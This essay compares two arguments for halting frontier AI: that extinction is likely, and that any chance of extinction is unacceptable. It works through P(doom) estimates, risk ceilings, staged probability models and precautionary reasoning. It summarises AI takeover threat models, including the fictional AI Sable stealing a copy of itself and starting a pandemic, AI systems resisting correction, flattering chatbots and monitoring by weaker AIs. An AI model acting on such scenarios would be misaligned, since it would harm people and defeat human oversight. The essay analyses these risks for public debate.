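# Two arguments for halting frontier AI: that extinction is likely, and that any chance of it is unacceptable

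## The two arguments and the rule they share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, currently including the newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Many of the companies that build them want to go further and build superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, public figures and campaign groups want governments to stop these companies, because superintelligence could kill everyone. They give two reasons. One is that building superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. The other is that even a low chance of extinction is reason enough to stop, since nobody should gamble with the whole species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the same distinction, between writers who expect almost certain doom and writers who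 reject even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation.

The fear of extinction starts from how developers make AI systems. A training process sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights, rather than developers writing the AI's behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the weights what goals the system will pursue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a system, if far more capable than people, might kill them deliberately to keep them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

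### What a halt can mean

A halt is any enforced stop to building more capable AI. Proposals differ first in when the halt would end. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no date and asks for a prohibition that lasts until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, which makes it a conditional moratorium. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted a treaty of this kind and think the halt might last decades. A permanent ban has no end condition, but on paper a conditional moratorium can look like one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote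 the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

Proposals also differ in what they would stop. The 2025 statement covers only superintelligence, and Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, supports it on the understanding that companies may keep building ordinary AI. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would stop development much earlier. It prohibits any training run above 10^24 computing operations, a level that some existing models exceed, and restricts research into better algorithms, but lets people keep using today's systems. People who worry about extinction need not support either kind of halt. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence warning in the Center for AI Safety's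 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which calls on governments to make the risk a priority but does not mention a halt.

### One rule, two numbers

Both arguments for a halt use the same rule, which is to halt development if the extinction probability exceeds the risk ceiling. The extinction probability, often called P(doom), is the chance that AI kills everyone if development continues. The risk ceiling is the highest extinction probability at which someone would still let development continue.

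The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gets to this rule by comparing the value of two futures. In simplified form, let H be the value of the future under a halt, let G be the value of the future if advanced AI arrives and people survive it, and count extinction as zero. If p is the extinction probability, going on is worth (1 − p) × G on average. That is more than H only if

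p < 1 − H/G.

The right-hand side is the risk ceiling. It is 50% if success would make the future twice as good as a halted one, and a little under 5% if success would make it only 5% better. So a ceiling of this kind depends on everything its holder believes about the benefits of AI and about life without it, including the background risk (the chance of death or extinction from other causes during a halt).

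People also set ceilings without any such calculation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson declares a ceiling of 2% and calls such a number a person's "Faust parameter", as Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. Someone else may treat the ceiling as a moral limit that no benefit can raise. A ceiling of exactly zero usually has to be a limit of that kind, because the formula yields zero only if the benefit of success is negligible compared with what is at stake. Jones reaches zero in one limiting case, where AI does not lengthen lives and people in the far future count as much as people today. Ordinary growth would then eventually bring nearly the same well-being, so the gamble would risk an endless future for a comparatively trivial gain.

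The high-probability argument rests on the estimate of how likely extinction is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds that if anyone develops superintelligence soon, with anything resembling current methods, "the most likely outcome is human extinction". Someone who accepts this needs to say very little about how much risk is acceptable, since most people's limit is surely lower than that.

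The zero-tolerance argument depends on how much risk is acceptable. *Can AI safely exist at all*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an AI with a 99% chance of being aligned with the good of humanity and other animals, and argues that nobody would accept a 1% chance of a plane crash. It concludes that "the only acceptable level of existential risk is zero" and that all AI research should stop permanently. The post also cites a survey figure of 10% for the danger, but its conclusion would be the same if the figure were 0.01%.

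In public debate, "zero tolerance" covers two claims. The strict zero-tolerance argument sets the ceiling on acceptable extinction risk at exactly zero, while the low-ceiling argument sets it very low but above zero. It is rarely clear from a slogan which one the speaker means. When Scher and colleagues write that "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", they commit themselves to a ceiling below 10%, but it might be 5%, one in a million or zero. Mowshowitz explicitly wants the risk to be very low before anyone builds superintelligence: "Not zero, but far lower than it is now".

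The two claims give different answers only when the probability is tiny. Häggström considers a 10^-30 chance that a new model ends civilisation and finds it hardly a cause for concern, because crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Anyone who accepts no risk at all would have to forbid the model, and would also have to explain why people may cross the street.

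The grid below applies the rule to four extinction probabilities and five ceilings. The 2% ceiling is Aaronson's, the 33% comes from one of Jones's models, and the 97% comes from Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies with and without superintelligence. One in 100 million is an example of a very strict ceiling above zero.

| Extinction probability | Ceiling: zero | Ceiling: one in 100 million | Ceiling: 2% | Ceiling: 33% | Ceiling: 97% |
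|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Halt | Halt | Halt | Halt | Go on |
| 10% | Halt | Halt | Halt | Go on | Go on |
| 0.1% | Halt | Halt | Go on | Go on | Go on |
| One in a billion | Halt | Go on | Go on | Go on | Go on |

The top right-hand cell is the surprising one. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely, but whose ceiling is 97%, should let development go on. Few people hold both views, but they are consistent, so a high probability alone is never enough to justify a halt. The high-probability argument also depends on the premise that the probability is above the ceiling. Its advocates can usually leave this premise unstated because hardly anyone disputes it.

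With a ceiling of zero, the answer is "halt" in every row, so the strict argument needs only the claim that the danger is above zero. In the 10% and 0.1% rows, the answer depends mostly on the ceiling. Two people who agree on 10% will still disagree about a halt if one has a ceiling of 2% and the other a ceiling of 33%. Better evidence about AI would lead them to agree only if it moved their estimate below 2% or above 33%.

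### Which probability

The rule works only if both numbers refer to the same event, under the same conditions and over the same period. Quoted figures often differ in at least one of these respects.

Some people use P(doom) for the death of everyone, while others include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that the term covers AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all future value, which the commenter thinks have quite different probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) introduces P(doom) as typically the chance of human extinction within this century, but then computes the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Ordinary usage may be narrower. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents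 did not count disempowerment as doom. One participant put disempowerment without mass death at 60% and thought mass death much less likely, so that person's P(doom) depended heavily on the definition.

Well-known estimates have the same defect. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance to things going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". People could survive a catastrophe of that size, but the figure circulates as a P(doom). The campaign group PauseAI, in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, cites an average estimate among AI researchers of 14% for "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" and asks whether the reader would board a plane with a 14% chance of crashing. The crash stands for extinction, but the 14% also includes other very bad outcomes. Including disasters that leave survivors raises the probability, but it should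 also raise the limit on acceptable risk, because most people would accept a larger chance of such a disaster than of extinction.

The next difference is between the probability of extinction given that someone builds superintelligence and the probability overall. Growiec and Prettner lay this out as a tree with four branchings. Transformative AI, their term for AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, arrives with probability p1. It takes over the important decisions with probability p2. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p3. If they do not, the AI may still resist correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong, with probability p4. Two of the paths end in doom, so

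P(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

With 50% at every step, the overall result is about 19%. If transformative AI has already arrived, p1 is 1 and the result doubles to about 38%. With a ceiling of 33%, the first figure leads to "go on" and the second to "halt", even though nothing about the danger has changed.

The second figure is the right one for a ceiling that comes from comparing futures, as Jones's does. If development continues and superintelligence never arrives, the world ends up roughly where a halt would have left it. That possibility has about the same value on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving the choice between having superintelligence and not having it. Comparing a 19% overall risk with a 33% ceiling of this kind is therefore an error, even if every estimate in the tree is correct.

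The phrase "if anyone builds it" also carries conditions, because MIRI's claim concerns superintelligence built soon and with something like current methods. A commenter on the LessWrong post about P(doom) objects that developers will be using different techniques by the time they build it, so an estimate based on present techniques may greatly overstate the actual risk. A commenter on another forum post, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, adds that people quote the number as if it were fixed, when effective global regulation might lower it a lot. Applying the rule requires the probability of extinction on the path that development would actually take without a halt, including any safety work and regulation along the way, and this can differ greatly from the risk of building superintelligence tomorrow.

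Finally, a risk per year or per model is much smaller than the total it adds up to. In one of Jones's examples, AI brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, which adds up to about 33% over 40 years. The 33% column in the grid refers to that total. Aaronson's 2% is likewise a ceiling for AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after the 35th, and several companies release new models every year.

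The LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI* extends this reasoning, arguing that anyone willing to accept a small risk of extinction now will be willing again later, and that enough repetitions make extinction nearly certain. A commenter replies that success with AI might bring lasting safety and so end the series of risks. If that is right, the risks add up only until someone builds a safe superintelligence, and the total up to that point is what should be compared with the ceiling. If each new system instead brings a new danger, even a very low ceiling per model gives no protection in the long run.

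## The argument that extinction is likely

The best-known case for a high probability of extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject this conclusion but think the book comes closer than any other text to a standard case for AI doom.

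### Five premises

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that training, not a programmer, sets an AI's weights. The online *Resources for Chapter 2* sum this up as "Grown, Not Crafted". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) repeats their comparison of AI developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't tell from its DNA how it will behave. Few people dispute this premise, which matters because developers can only reward behaviour and guess at the goal behind it.

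The next premise is that training does not settle what an AI comes to want, or, in the heading of the online *Resources for Chapter 4*, "You Don't Get What You Train For". An AI "wants" something in this sense if it acts as if it did, whether or not it has feelings. A chess program, for example, defends its queen and sets traps as if it wanted to win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training any system to succeed at hard tasks produces goals of this kind, but many different goals lead to the same behaviour during training. Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might end up caring about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and in every case the developers would see a red barn. The difference would show only in new circumstances, or once the AI was clever enough to find better ways of getting approving looks. Yudkowsky and Soares cite evolution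 as a precedent. It favoured people who left descendants, but those people came to like ice cream and invented contraception.

Most of the goals that could emerge in this way would lead to human extinction, even if the AI hated no one. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw materials, including those people need to survive, and with nobody left to switch the AI off or build a rival.

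*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, and compares it to a modern army fighting a cavalry regiment from 1825. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives some of the reasons. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying human games, went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days. The book includes a long story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic factories that copy themselves.

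Finally, there is no second try. Developers can experiment on an AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but whatever makes it safe must still work when the AI, or its successor, is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares call these two periods "Before" and "After", in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a method works Before and fails After, nobody is left to correct it. They compare this with space probes, which engineers can test only on Earth. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* answers the objection that a probe can receive software updates after launch. It argues that an antenna does not make a probe accessible, and that extreme care reduces this kind of danger without removing it.

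### How certain the authors are

On a page of the book's website titled *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their title expresses complete certainty. They mean it the way someone means "You'll die!" when a friend is about to drink poison. The friend might reach a hospital where a brilliant doctor improvises a cure, and might survive paralysed from the neck down. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out such miracles with AI, but they think it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

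Other reports also suggest that they are highly confident. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Max Harms, who researches AI safety at MIRI, replies to one of the book's reviewers in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He guesses that Yudkowsky would say about 99%, given a strong superintelligence and no breakthrough in safety, though Yudkowsky avoids stating such numbers. Harms adds that this pessimism comes from years of failed attempts to find a solution, and that a lay reader would be making a mistake to become equally pessimistic after one short book. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical LessWrong post, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible and objects only to a probability above 98%. Much of the dispute over the book is about whether the probability is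 that high, which makes little difference to whether governments should halt development. Someone who would accept at most a 33% risk would want a halt at 60% as much as at 99%.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%. He makes a different argument in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), which is that people cannot control superintelligence even in principle. He argues that nobody can predict exactly what a much smarter system will do, since anyone who could would be just as smart. He also argues that nobody could follow a full explanation of its decisions, or prove that a system that keeps changing itself contains no dangerous fault.

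Yampolskiy argues that obedience would not solve the problem. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys literally, it may stop in the middle of a motorway. If it works out what the passenger needs and drives to a rest stop, it is safer, but it has started making the passenger's decisions. He compares lasting safety to perpetual motion, because the safeguards would have to work forever on a system that keeps getting more capable.

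Yampolskiy's argument that control can never be perfect is a good one against anyone who promises zero risk, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is nearly certain. The total risk depends on the yearly risk. A constant risk would have to be nearly 7% a year to reach 99.9% in a century, while a risk of 0.01% a year would come to about 1%. The argument doesn't establish which of these is closer to the truth. An AI outside human control might also care about people, or ignore them. To rule out those possibilities, Yampolskiy needs something like Yudkowsky and Soares's premises about goals.

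### What has to be true

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs all five of its premises to be true, so its probability is the product of each premise's probability given the earlier ones. If each of these probabilities is 90%, the product is 0.9^5, or 59%. It rises to 95% if each is 99%, and falls to 50% if each is about 87%. The first premise is close to certain, so nearly all the doubt is about the other four.

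The argument must also apply to the AI that companies will actually build. Read broadly, "current techniques" means training large neural networks that nobody understands well, which is still how companies make frontier AI in late 2026. Read narrowly, it means particular, fast-changing methods of shaping an AI's behaviour, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A commenter on Harms's post notes that the leading companies have moved beyond the original form of RLHF, and Harms doubts that it will play much part in building superintelligence. The broad reading fits the facts but requires the sweeping claim that no improvement within this whole way of making AI would be enough. The narrow reading is easier to defend but may be out of date before anyone builds a superintelligence.

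The "if" distinguishes the risk of building superintelligence from the overall chance of extinction. Harlan Stewart of MIRI insisted on this distinction when the podcaster Shapira asked for his P(doom). According to Harms, the authors are confident about what would happen if someone built superintelligence but uncertain whether anyone will, and MIRI's main hope is a ban that gives safety research time to catch up.

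### Three open questions

Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled. The first is how hard it is to give an AI goals that are safe for people, a task called alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where small faults can be disastrous. Kraus replies that other comparisons are more encouraging. Nuclear weapons developed from explosives, whereas superintelligence would develop from mostly harmless chat assistants. Kraus adds that AI development, unlike evolution, has engineers who can pause it, run tests and make changes.

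His main reason for optimism is that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Harms compares this to hiring an untrustworthy contractor to write a bank's software, where checking 90% of the code would not make the money 90% safe. The objection is serious if people must accept a finished solution from the AI, but weaker if the AI contributes many small results that people can test separately. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are both useful enough to help and safe enough to use.

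The argument also depends on whether a misaligned AI would succeed. Kraus points out that people could strengthen every obstacle Sable overcomes. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten security, and cheaper AI systems could watch the powerful ones for signs of plotting. Other AI agents might also resist a takeover, unless they were misaligned too and joined it.

Kraus finds it implausible that a world with AI as capable as Sable would be so unprepared before superintelligence arrives. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, yet its makers barely test it, no meaningful regulation exists and nobody suspects AI when a plague breaks out. In reality, Europe already regulates AI through its AI Act.

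Kraus also questions the clean break between Before and After. Safety methods may have no chance to adapt if capabilities jump suddenly, but if capabilities grow gradually, developers can use each generation of AI to help secure the next. The "no second try" premise is true in either case, since extinction is final, but with gradual progress the AI involved in that one try would differ much less from earlier systems.

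### An estimate of 2.6%

These doubts show that Yudkowsky and Soares have not proved their case. They don't show how likely extinction is. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, the reviewer whom Harms answers, put numbers on five things that could prevent disaster. Each number assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Harms reworded the stages with the blogger's agreement, and they come to this:

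| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make it safe | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| Alarming incidents lead to a worldwide shutdown | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

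The multiplication is correct. The result covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, but only from misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog adds about 8% for other kinds of disaster, such as people using AI to kill, which brings the total to roughly 10%.

The first factor looks modest, but it covers the whole future, however distant, and includes the chance of a global ban. The fourth includes the chance of a ban after an alarming event. Counting possible bans is reasonable in a forecast but misleading when deciding whether to halt development, because the halt would then be part of the reason the risk looks too low to justify one. Without these two factors, the remaining numbers give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. Someone who proposes to continue for now and stop if something alarming happens can keep the fourth factor, which gives 2.9%.

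The two alignment factors matter most and together amount to a 91% chance that developers will make AI safe in time. Bentham's Bulldog argues that human trainers, unlike evolution, can anticipate new situations and prepare an AI for them, and that existing models are mostly friendly. Harms thinks the models look friendly because they are too weak to do much damage. He cites several chatbots that turned hostile or flattered their users, and argues that training on human approval teaches an AI to please people, so slaveholders who used it would get an AI that defended slavery.

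A commenter on Harms's post objects that a safe AI needs only to act well in its role and avoid irreversible mistakes, not to have solved ethics. That seems the right standard for survival, and it is much easier to meet than moral perfection. Harms makes a stronger point when he accuses Bentham's Bulldog of counting the same evidence twice. One of the blogger's reasons for hope at the third stage is that developers can steer an AI with reinforcement learning, but the third stage begins only if such training has already failed. If the 70% at that stage drops to 30%, the final result rises from 2.6% to 6%.

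Harms also disputes the 60% chance of a shutdown. The AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, band together, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about one in three. Harms borrows this calculation from Bentham's Bulldog to use against him, though it relies on the same method Harms is criticising. Harms thinks a disaster such as an AI-designed bioweapon might instead lead governments to take over the research and race each other. With a 30% chance of a shutdown and the lower figure for alignment, the estimate rises to about 11%.

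On the last factor, Harms says that an AI that had got this far undetected could have money, human helpers and access to laboratories, and could simply use robots with guns. Even if Harms is completely right, raising this factor from 80% to 100% increases the original estimate only from 2.6% to 3.2%.

### Why multiplying stages can mislead

Yudkowsky has long objected to estimates of this kind. The article *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* sets out his objection, with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its main example. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages and had at most a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. A 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have given him only 25%. Anyone who had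 watched Trump pass four stages should have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than Silver thought, and raised his chances of passing the last two.

The same article describes two more traps. Some routes to the outcome may skip stages, and people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list of stages gives a lower final probability. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he did assume at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms doubts that Bentham's Bulldog adjusted his numbers enough, and the double counting at the third stage suggests that Harms is right.

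Harms also lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. People could misuse an obedient AI, one rogue system could threaten everyone even if most systems were safe, or humans could gradually lose their influence as AI outcompeted them. But TFD argues in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that people who list many routes and overestimate the probability of each will overstate the total. They seldom state that total, so the exaggeration is hard to spot.

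### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a similar method in *AI Survival Stories* and get a far wider range of results. They ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years and find four main ways. In a technical plateau, science never produces AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, people ban such AI. If alignment succeeds, powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy people. With oversight, people reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a goal.

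They see obstacles to each of the four safeguards. A technical plateau would have to last for millennia despite the talent and money going into AI. A ban needs rivals to cooperate when each would gain by defecting. Alignment may fail because AI and people compete for resources. They note, though, that survival requires only that AI be indifferent to people, not benevolent. Oversight must be nearly perfect, because small risks accumulate over thousands of years. Yampolskiy makes a similar argument, but here it lowers the odds of only one of the four safeguards.

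Cappelen and colleagues then calculate P(doom) for several hypothetical people. Their definition of doom covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. The first column of results below is theirs. The second leaves out the chance of a ban, and the third also leaves out the chance of a technical plateau, to show the risk if someone builds very powerful AI.

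| Imaginary person | All four stories | No ban | Powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist (90% for each story) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist (50% for each) | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Alignment fan (alignment 50%, oversight 40%) | 21.6% | 27% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan (ban 30%, alignment 20%) | 47.9% | 68.4% | 72% |
| Pessimist (10% for each) | 65.6% | 72.9% | 81% |

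The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's because four moderate disagreements multiply. Someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance gets a P(doom) between 32% and 81% (the paper misprints the lower figure as 24%). Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and defend a figure of at least 5%. They argue that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work to get below 5%. Even the pessimist is much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky. To reach 98% once powerful AI exists, someone would have to think alignment and oversight were each about 99% likely to fail.

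The table also shows why linked failures matter. Someone who gives the strong optimist and the pessimist even odds of being right should average their results, which puts the chance of doom at about 33%. Multiplying the average 50% chance of failure across the four safeguards gives only 6.25%, because it treats the failures as independent. But once one safeguard has failed, the pessimist is nine times as likely to be right as the optimist, so the chance that the next one fails rises from 50% to 82%. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) likewise argues that for someone with no idea how strong the safeguards are, the links between them make doom more likely than it first appears. The effect is probably strongest between alignment and oversight, which share many of the same difficulties. The absence of a technical plateau is much weaker evidence that alignment is hard.

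The estimate may also be too high. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For instance, many superhuman AIs might coexist, each too weak to overpower the others. Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound, and estimates built from particular stories of destruction as lower bounds. Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their list may be incomplete but doubt that they have missed much. The result is an upper bound only if the probabilities that go into it are sound, and someone who underestimates how far the failures are linked can still get a number that is too low.

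### If the argument is half right

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about everything except alignment, and developers have an even chance of solving it in time, the probability of extinction is 50%. That is still higher than all but the most permissive limits on acceptable risk. The high-probability argument can therefore support a halt even if its hardest premise, that alignment won't be solved in time, is much less certain than they claim.

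The argument that extinction is likely fails if all of Bentham's Bulldog's numbers are right, but he still considers the risk serious. He calls himself "a rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the question, yet thinks a reader is much more likely to be killed or disempowered by misaligned AI than to die in a car accident. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the situation is dire, but he wants more alignment research and other safety measures, and worries that near-certainty of doom makes everything except a ban look futile. Harms answers that MIRI does alignment research too, and that the real dispute is whether this work can succeed without a halt to give it time. Kraus, who also rejects near-certainty, ends his review by saying that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. Bentham's Bulldog's figures justify a halt if the highest acceptable risk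 is Aaronson's 2%, but not if it is 33%, even after adding the 8% for other disasters and assuming no chance of a ban.

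## The argument that no chance of extinction is acceptable

Some people would want a halt at any estimate above zero. The journalist Jonathan Schell gave a classic statement of this view, about nuclear war, in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He argues that every other risk falls within human life, whereas extinction would end human life, leaving nobody to take risks, pursue purposes or try again. He concludes that once people learn that a nuclear war might cause extinction, they should act as though they knew it would.

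### A loss that no benefit offsets

Schell supports this with a mathematical analogy, writing that the stake is infinite and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". Taken literally, the analogy proves too much, because it makes a 1% chance of extinction as bad as a 99% chance. Either probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite. By that reasoning, a disarmament treaty that cut the risk from 50% to 1% would achieve nothing.

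Lexical priority expresses the same conviction without this defect. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only between words that share a first letter. Someone who gives extinction lexical priority compares options by their probability of extinction and considers everything else only to break ties. A 1% risk is then better than a 50% risk, but neither a cure for cancer nor any amount of wealth can make up for even a slightly higher chance of extinction. This person would therefore choose a halt if it carried no chance of extinction and continuing carried any.

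The usual reason for rejecting any chance of extinction is that extinction is total and irreversible. People recover from wars and plagues, learn from them and compensate some of the victims. After extinction, nobody is left to do this or to enjoy the benefits that made the gamble attractive.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes several arguments of this kind from environmental ethics. The economist Jonathan Aldred holds that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that people should respond to a plausible threat of mass rights violations as they would to a certain one, provided that they can prevent it without giving up their own rights. He adds that the people who profit from burning fossil fuels are mostly not the ones who will suffer for it. The same objection applies to AI, because a few companies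 would collect much of the profit from a technology that endangers everyone.

Catriona McKinnon, a political theorist, gives lexical priority to making the worst-off people as well off as possible. She compares two mistakes about climate change. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people pay for precautions that turn out to be pointless. In "Methane Nightmare", they take none and leave later generations a planet on which survival is difficult or impossible. She argues that the second mistake is so much worse that people must take precautions without knowing how likely the nightmare is. Her reasoning fits extinction less well than it fits a ruined planet, because extinction leaves no later generations to be worst off. The argument would then rest only on the wrong done to the people whom AI kills.

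It is hard to derive lexical priority from that wrong alone. Each person's own death is total and irreversible, yet people ski, drive and have optional surgery. If someone may risk death for ordinary benefits, putting the death of everyone beyond all trade-offs requires some further feature. One candidate is consent, because skiers choose their own risk, while AI companies choose for everybody. But this objection applies to all imposed risks, including small ones that people accept every day, and Häggström notes that giving every affected person a veto would in effect prohibit large projects. Schell points to the loss of every later generation and of everything people have ever worked for. Someone unmoved by that can still think extinction is eight billion times as bad as one death, but because that multiple is finite, ordinary benefits could outweigh a small enough probability of extinction.

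Calling a risk of extinction unacceptable doesn't always imply that avoiding it has lexical priority. In *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, Torres (2022) calls even a low probability of catastrophe "an unacceptable risk", but reaches that conclusion by multiplying the probability by the consequences. That product shrinks as the probability shrinks, so the reasoning supports a low limit on the acceptable probability, but not a limit of zero.

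### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Another argument for a halt relies on the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, that people should guard against serious harm before science has proved the danger. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this duty now covers AI. It reasons that states must act to protect the right to life because scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence and proof might come too late. However, the paper defends a duty to regulate AI, which is much weaker than a duty to halt it.

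Justifying a halt requires a more demanding rule, and the usual choice is maximin. Someone who follows maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. The worst outcome of building superintelligence is extinction, while the worst outcome of a halt seems to be that people go on suffering from poverty and disease as they do now, so maximin favours the halt.

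Maximin is a bad general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option that yields either 7 or 6 and one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up eight units in the good case to gain one in the bad case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) therefore reserves maximin for situations that meet conditions he takes from John Rawls. People must lack the relevant probabilities or have good reason to doubt them, they must care little for the gains they would give up, and the options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes. In a later version, Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. He argues that climate change meets his conditions. AI meets some of them better than others.

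AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. Estimates of the chance of extinction run from well under 1% to more than 99%, and there are no earlier cases from which to calculate a frequency. But not everyone who wants a halt can appeal to this ignorance. Yudkowsky and Soares think they know that extinction is overwhelmingly likely, so they don't need maximin. Someone who is sure only that the probability is between 5% and 50% also knows enough to say that it exceeds a ceiling of 2%.

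Extinction is obviously unacceptable, but the outcome that maximin guarantees must also be acceptable, and this is less clear. Most people can accept a world without superintelligence, since they live in one, but a patient with a disease that only AI could cure in time might not. Maximin also gives no answer if a halted world could itself end in extinction, perhaps from an engineered pandemic, because both options then have the same worst outcome.

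The requirement of realism excludes far-fetched threats. Leben (2020), in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, recalls a lawsuit to stop physicists from switching on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, in case it created a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, though none called it impossible. The threat from AI meets the requirement much more easily, given that the heads of three leading AI companies have signed a public warning about it. But anyone who adopts the requirement has already moved away from zero tolerance, because it lets people ignore a danger that is possible but not credible.

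The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. In the climate case, Gardiner could cite estimates that stabilising emissions would cost only 2% of world production. The promised gains from AI are much larger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues for precaution but still describes them as "too great for us to forgo its development", and Leben's list includes an end to poverty, disease and war. Halting only superintelligence would let people keep the benefits of today's systems, but they would still forgo the largest of the promised gains.

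Aldred avoids this problem by taking "care little for the gains" to mean that no gain could outweigh the catastrophe. AI then meets the condition, but only for someone who already believes that nothing outweighs extinction, so the appeal to precaution adds nothing to the argument from lexical priority.

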